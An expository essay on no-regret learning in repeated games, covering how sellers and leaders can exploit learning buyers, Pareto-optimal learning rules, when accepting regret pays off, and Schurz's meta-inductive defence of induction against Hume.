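A no-regret policy can take a long time to protect the learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a game in which the learner loses very little by making the wrong choice. When the leader plays up, the leader earns 1 if the learner plays left, and the learner earns, say, 0.01 by playing right. All other payoffs are 0. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best reply is right whenever the leader plays up with positive probability. But if the learner always plays left while the leader plays up half the time, the learner's average swap regret is only 0.005, and the leader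 earns 0.5 per round.

### An auction that takes everything

An opponent can exploit a learner and take its entire gain from trade. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. In their example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random, and is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round.

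Suppose there are 12,000 rounds, and the buyer can bid either 0, which never wins, or 1, which always wins. The seller gives the item away for the first 6,000 rounds and charges 1 afterwards. The buyer uses a separate mean-based policy for each possible value:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer always does so.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second. The accumulated gain keeps the buyer bidding 1 until the end.
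- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer's gains run out after about 8,000 rounds, and the buyer stops bidding 1.

The seller earns 2,000 points between rounds 6,000 and 8,000, when the buyer always buys. After that, the buyer buys half the time, and the seller earns another 2,000. The total is 4,000 points, compared with 3,000 from the best fixed price.

With more possible bids and carefully timed free and expensive periods, the seller can earn nearly the whole average value of the item, which is 1/2 per round or 6,000 points here. The buyer is left with almost nothing, yet has no regret, because no fixed rule for choosing a bid based on the item's value would have done better. The same auction works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values follow the same distribution.

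Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying more than the item is worth looks obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A buyer who doesn't know the plan cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly. The researchers also cite evidence that bidders for advertisements on the search engine Bing behave much as no-regret learners would.

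A buyer who never bids above the item's value is safer but still exploitable. In the example, a seller who lowers the minimum bid over time can earn 3,500 points from such a buyer. The buyer can prevent this with a learning rule in which, for each value, they also measure regret against how they would have behaved if the item had been worth less. A buyer with a value of 1/2 would then copy their own behaviour at 1/4 and stop overpaying. Against this rule, the seller can earn no more than the best fixed price yields, apart from an amount per round that vanishes in the long run. The extra comparison matters because low swap regret among actions alone does not always protect a learner with private information.

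### Which learning rule should an agent commit to?

Exploitation does not always hurt the learner. In the bait-and-switch game, the learner ended with 0 points, the same as if the leader had committed to playing top half the time. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) reports that in some contract problems, both sides earn more when the learner uses a rule that the other side can manipulate.

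They therefore ask which learning rules an agent could sensibly commit to without knowing the opponent's payoffs. The opponent sees the rule and plays the best long-run response to it. One rule Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much per round in the long run whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and strictly more for some of them. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

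Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare rules by their "menus". A rule's menu is the set of long-run joint distributions of play that an opponent can bring about against it. An opponent who knows the rule picks their favourite item from the menu. Blackwell's approachability theorem determines which menus are possible.

All rules with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, which lies inside the menu of every no-regret rule. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that these rules are Pareto-optimal. In large classes of games, however, other rules dominate exponential weights and many other forms of smooth fictitious play.

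Low swap regret is still not the best choice for everyone. Infinitely many other rules are Pareto-optimal, and the rule that dominates exponential weights often does not have low swap regret. An agent with a good guess about the opponent's payoffs could start with the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit both sides. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe how to do this while keeping external regret low, in case the guess is wrong.

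### When lower regret means a lower payoff

If the opponent is also learning, an agent may do better by accepting some regret. Consider an inspector and a worker with the following payoffs, the inspector's first:

| | Worker works | Worker shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2, 0 |
| Don't inspect | 1, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

If the inspector and the worker both have vanishing swap regret, play approaches the game's only correlated equilibrium, in which each randomizes evenly and the inspector averages 0.5. Suppose the inspector instead inspects at random in 55 per cent of rounds, whatever the worker does. A learning worker discovers that working yields 0.5 and shirking only 0.45, and soon works almost all the time. The inspector then averages 0.89. The inspector's average regret is about 0.11, because never inspecting would have yielded 1 against a worker who always works. This calculation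 holds the worker's actions fixed, although a worker who was never inspected would not have kept working.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, show that such games are common. In their model, two players each choose a learning rule before the repeated game starts. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes), at least one player would gain by abandoning low swap regret and playing a fixed Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an important exception, because commitment brings no advantage there. Brown and colleagues also find games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret can only gain by relaxing their standard from swap regret to external regret.

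A player needs to know the opponent's payoffs to work out a Stackelberg strategy. Brown and colleagues show that a player can learn the strategy by watching how the opponent responds. This may take exponentially many rounds in the number of actions if the opponent uses a mean-based rule, but in the same games it takes only polynomially many against any opponent with low swap regret. A no-regret policy is therefore most attractive to an agent who knows little about the opponent.

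Low regret can also benefit people outside the game. Two sellers who both tolerate regret may be able to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* presents a proposal to regulate pricing algorithms by requiring them to behave competitively, with low swap regret as the test.

### Can regret theorems justify induction?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz applies regret theorems to the much older question of why anyone should expect past patterns to continue. David Hume argued that the past success of induction cannot justify relying on it, because the argument already assumes that past success will continue. Wesley Salmon added that someone who always predicts the opposite of past patterns could argue, just as circularly, that their method will succeed from now on because it has failed so far.

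Hans Reichenbach suggested defending induction as the best method available, whether or not it is reliable. But nobody can rule out in advance that a clairvoyant would predict better. Schurz therefore applies the argument instead to the choice among prediction methods. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* describes this as a refinement of Reichenbach's approach.

Schurz considers m methods whose predictions and track records are accessible. Each predicts a number between 0 and 1 in every round. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of these numbers, using exponential weights based on past success. For convex measures of error, the meta-inductivist's average score after n rounds is below that of the best method by at most

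1.77 √(ln m / n),

whatever the events are. With ten methods, the bound is 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. If one of the ten is a genuine clairvoyant, the meta-inductivist will come to rely on that person.

Yes-or-no predictions cannot be averaged, and Schurz thinks a solution to Hume's problem should not rely on the timing assumption that randomizing requires. He instead proposes a group of forecasters who divide their predictions according to the methods' weights. If the methods that predict rain have 70 per cent of the weight, seven forecasters out of ten predict rain. The guarantee then holds approximately for the group's average score.

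The theorem alone gives no reason to prefer induction, so Schurz adds that inductive methods have so far predicted better than their accessible rivals. A meta-inductivist should therefore continue to favour them. Schurz argues that this reasoning is not circular, because a mathematical proof, rather than past success, justifies the rule for weighing track records.

One objection comes from David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, by which all prediction methods do equally well on average if every possible sequence of events is equally likely. Wolpert argued that Schurz's account must favour a prior that is friendly to induction. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that his account does not depend on any particular prior. This reply seems right, since the regret bound holds for each sequence separately. If events are like fair coin tosses,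 the meta-inductivist does neither better nor worse than anyone else. Schurz accepts that the best available method may still be poor.

Critics also often object to the restriction to finitely many accessible methods. Schurz replies that nobody can use a method whose predictions are unavailable, so such methods are irrelevant to the choice. But people also keep inventing new methods, and in a separate paper on the pool of strategies, Sterkenburg argues that the justification needs a form of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. Schurz has extended the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. If the number of methods doubled every round, ln m / n would stay at about 0.69 and the bound would never become informative.

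The step from meta-induction to ordinary induction is harder to defend. Henderson (2023) criticizes this step in *Crossing Levels*. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, says the dispute concerns an approximation condition that Henderson considers untenable. More generally, the theorem supports using the weighted average, which may differ from what any inductive method predicts. It supports an inductive method only to the extent that the method's past success has given it most of the weight.

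Schurz's bound also leaves a gap because it compares total scores from the first round, whereas Hume's question is about what comes next. In the weather example, if 10,000 rainy days followed 10,000 sunny ones, a meta-inductivist who weighs constant forecasts of sun and rain could be wrong on nearly all the rainy days and still be within the bound.
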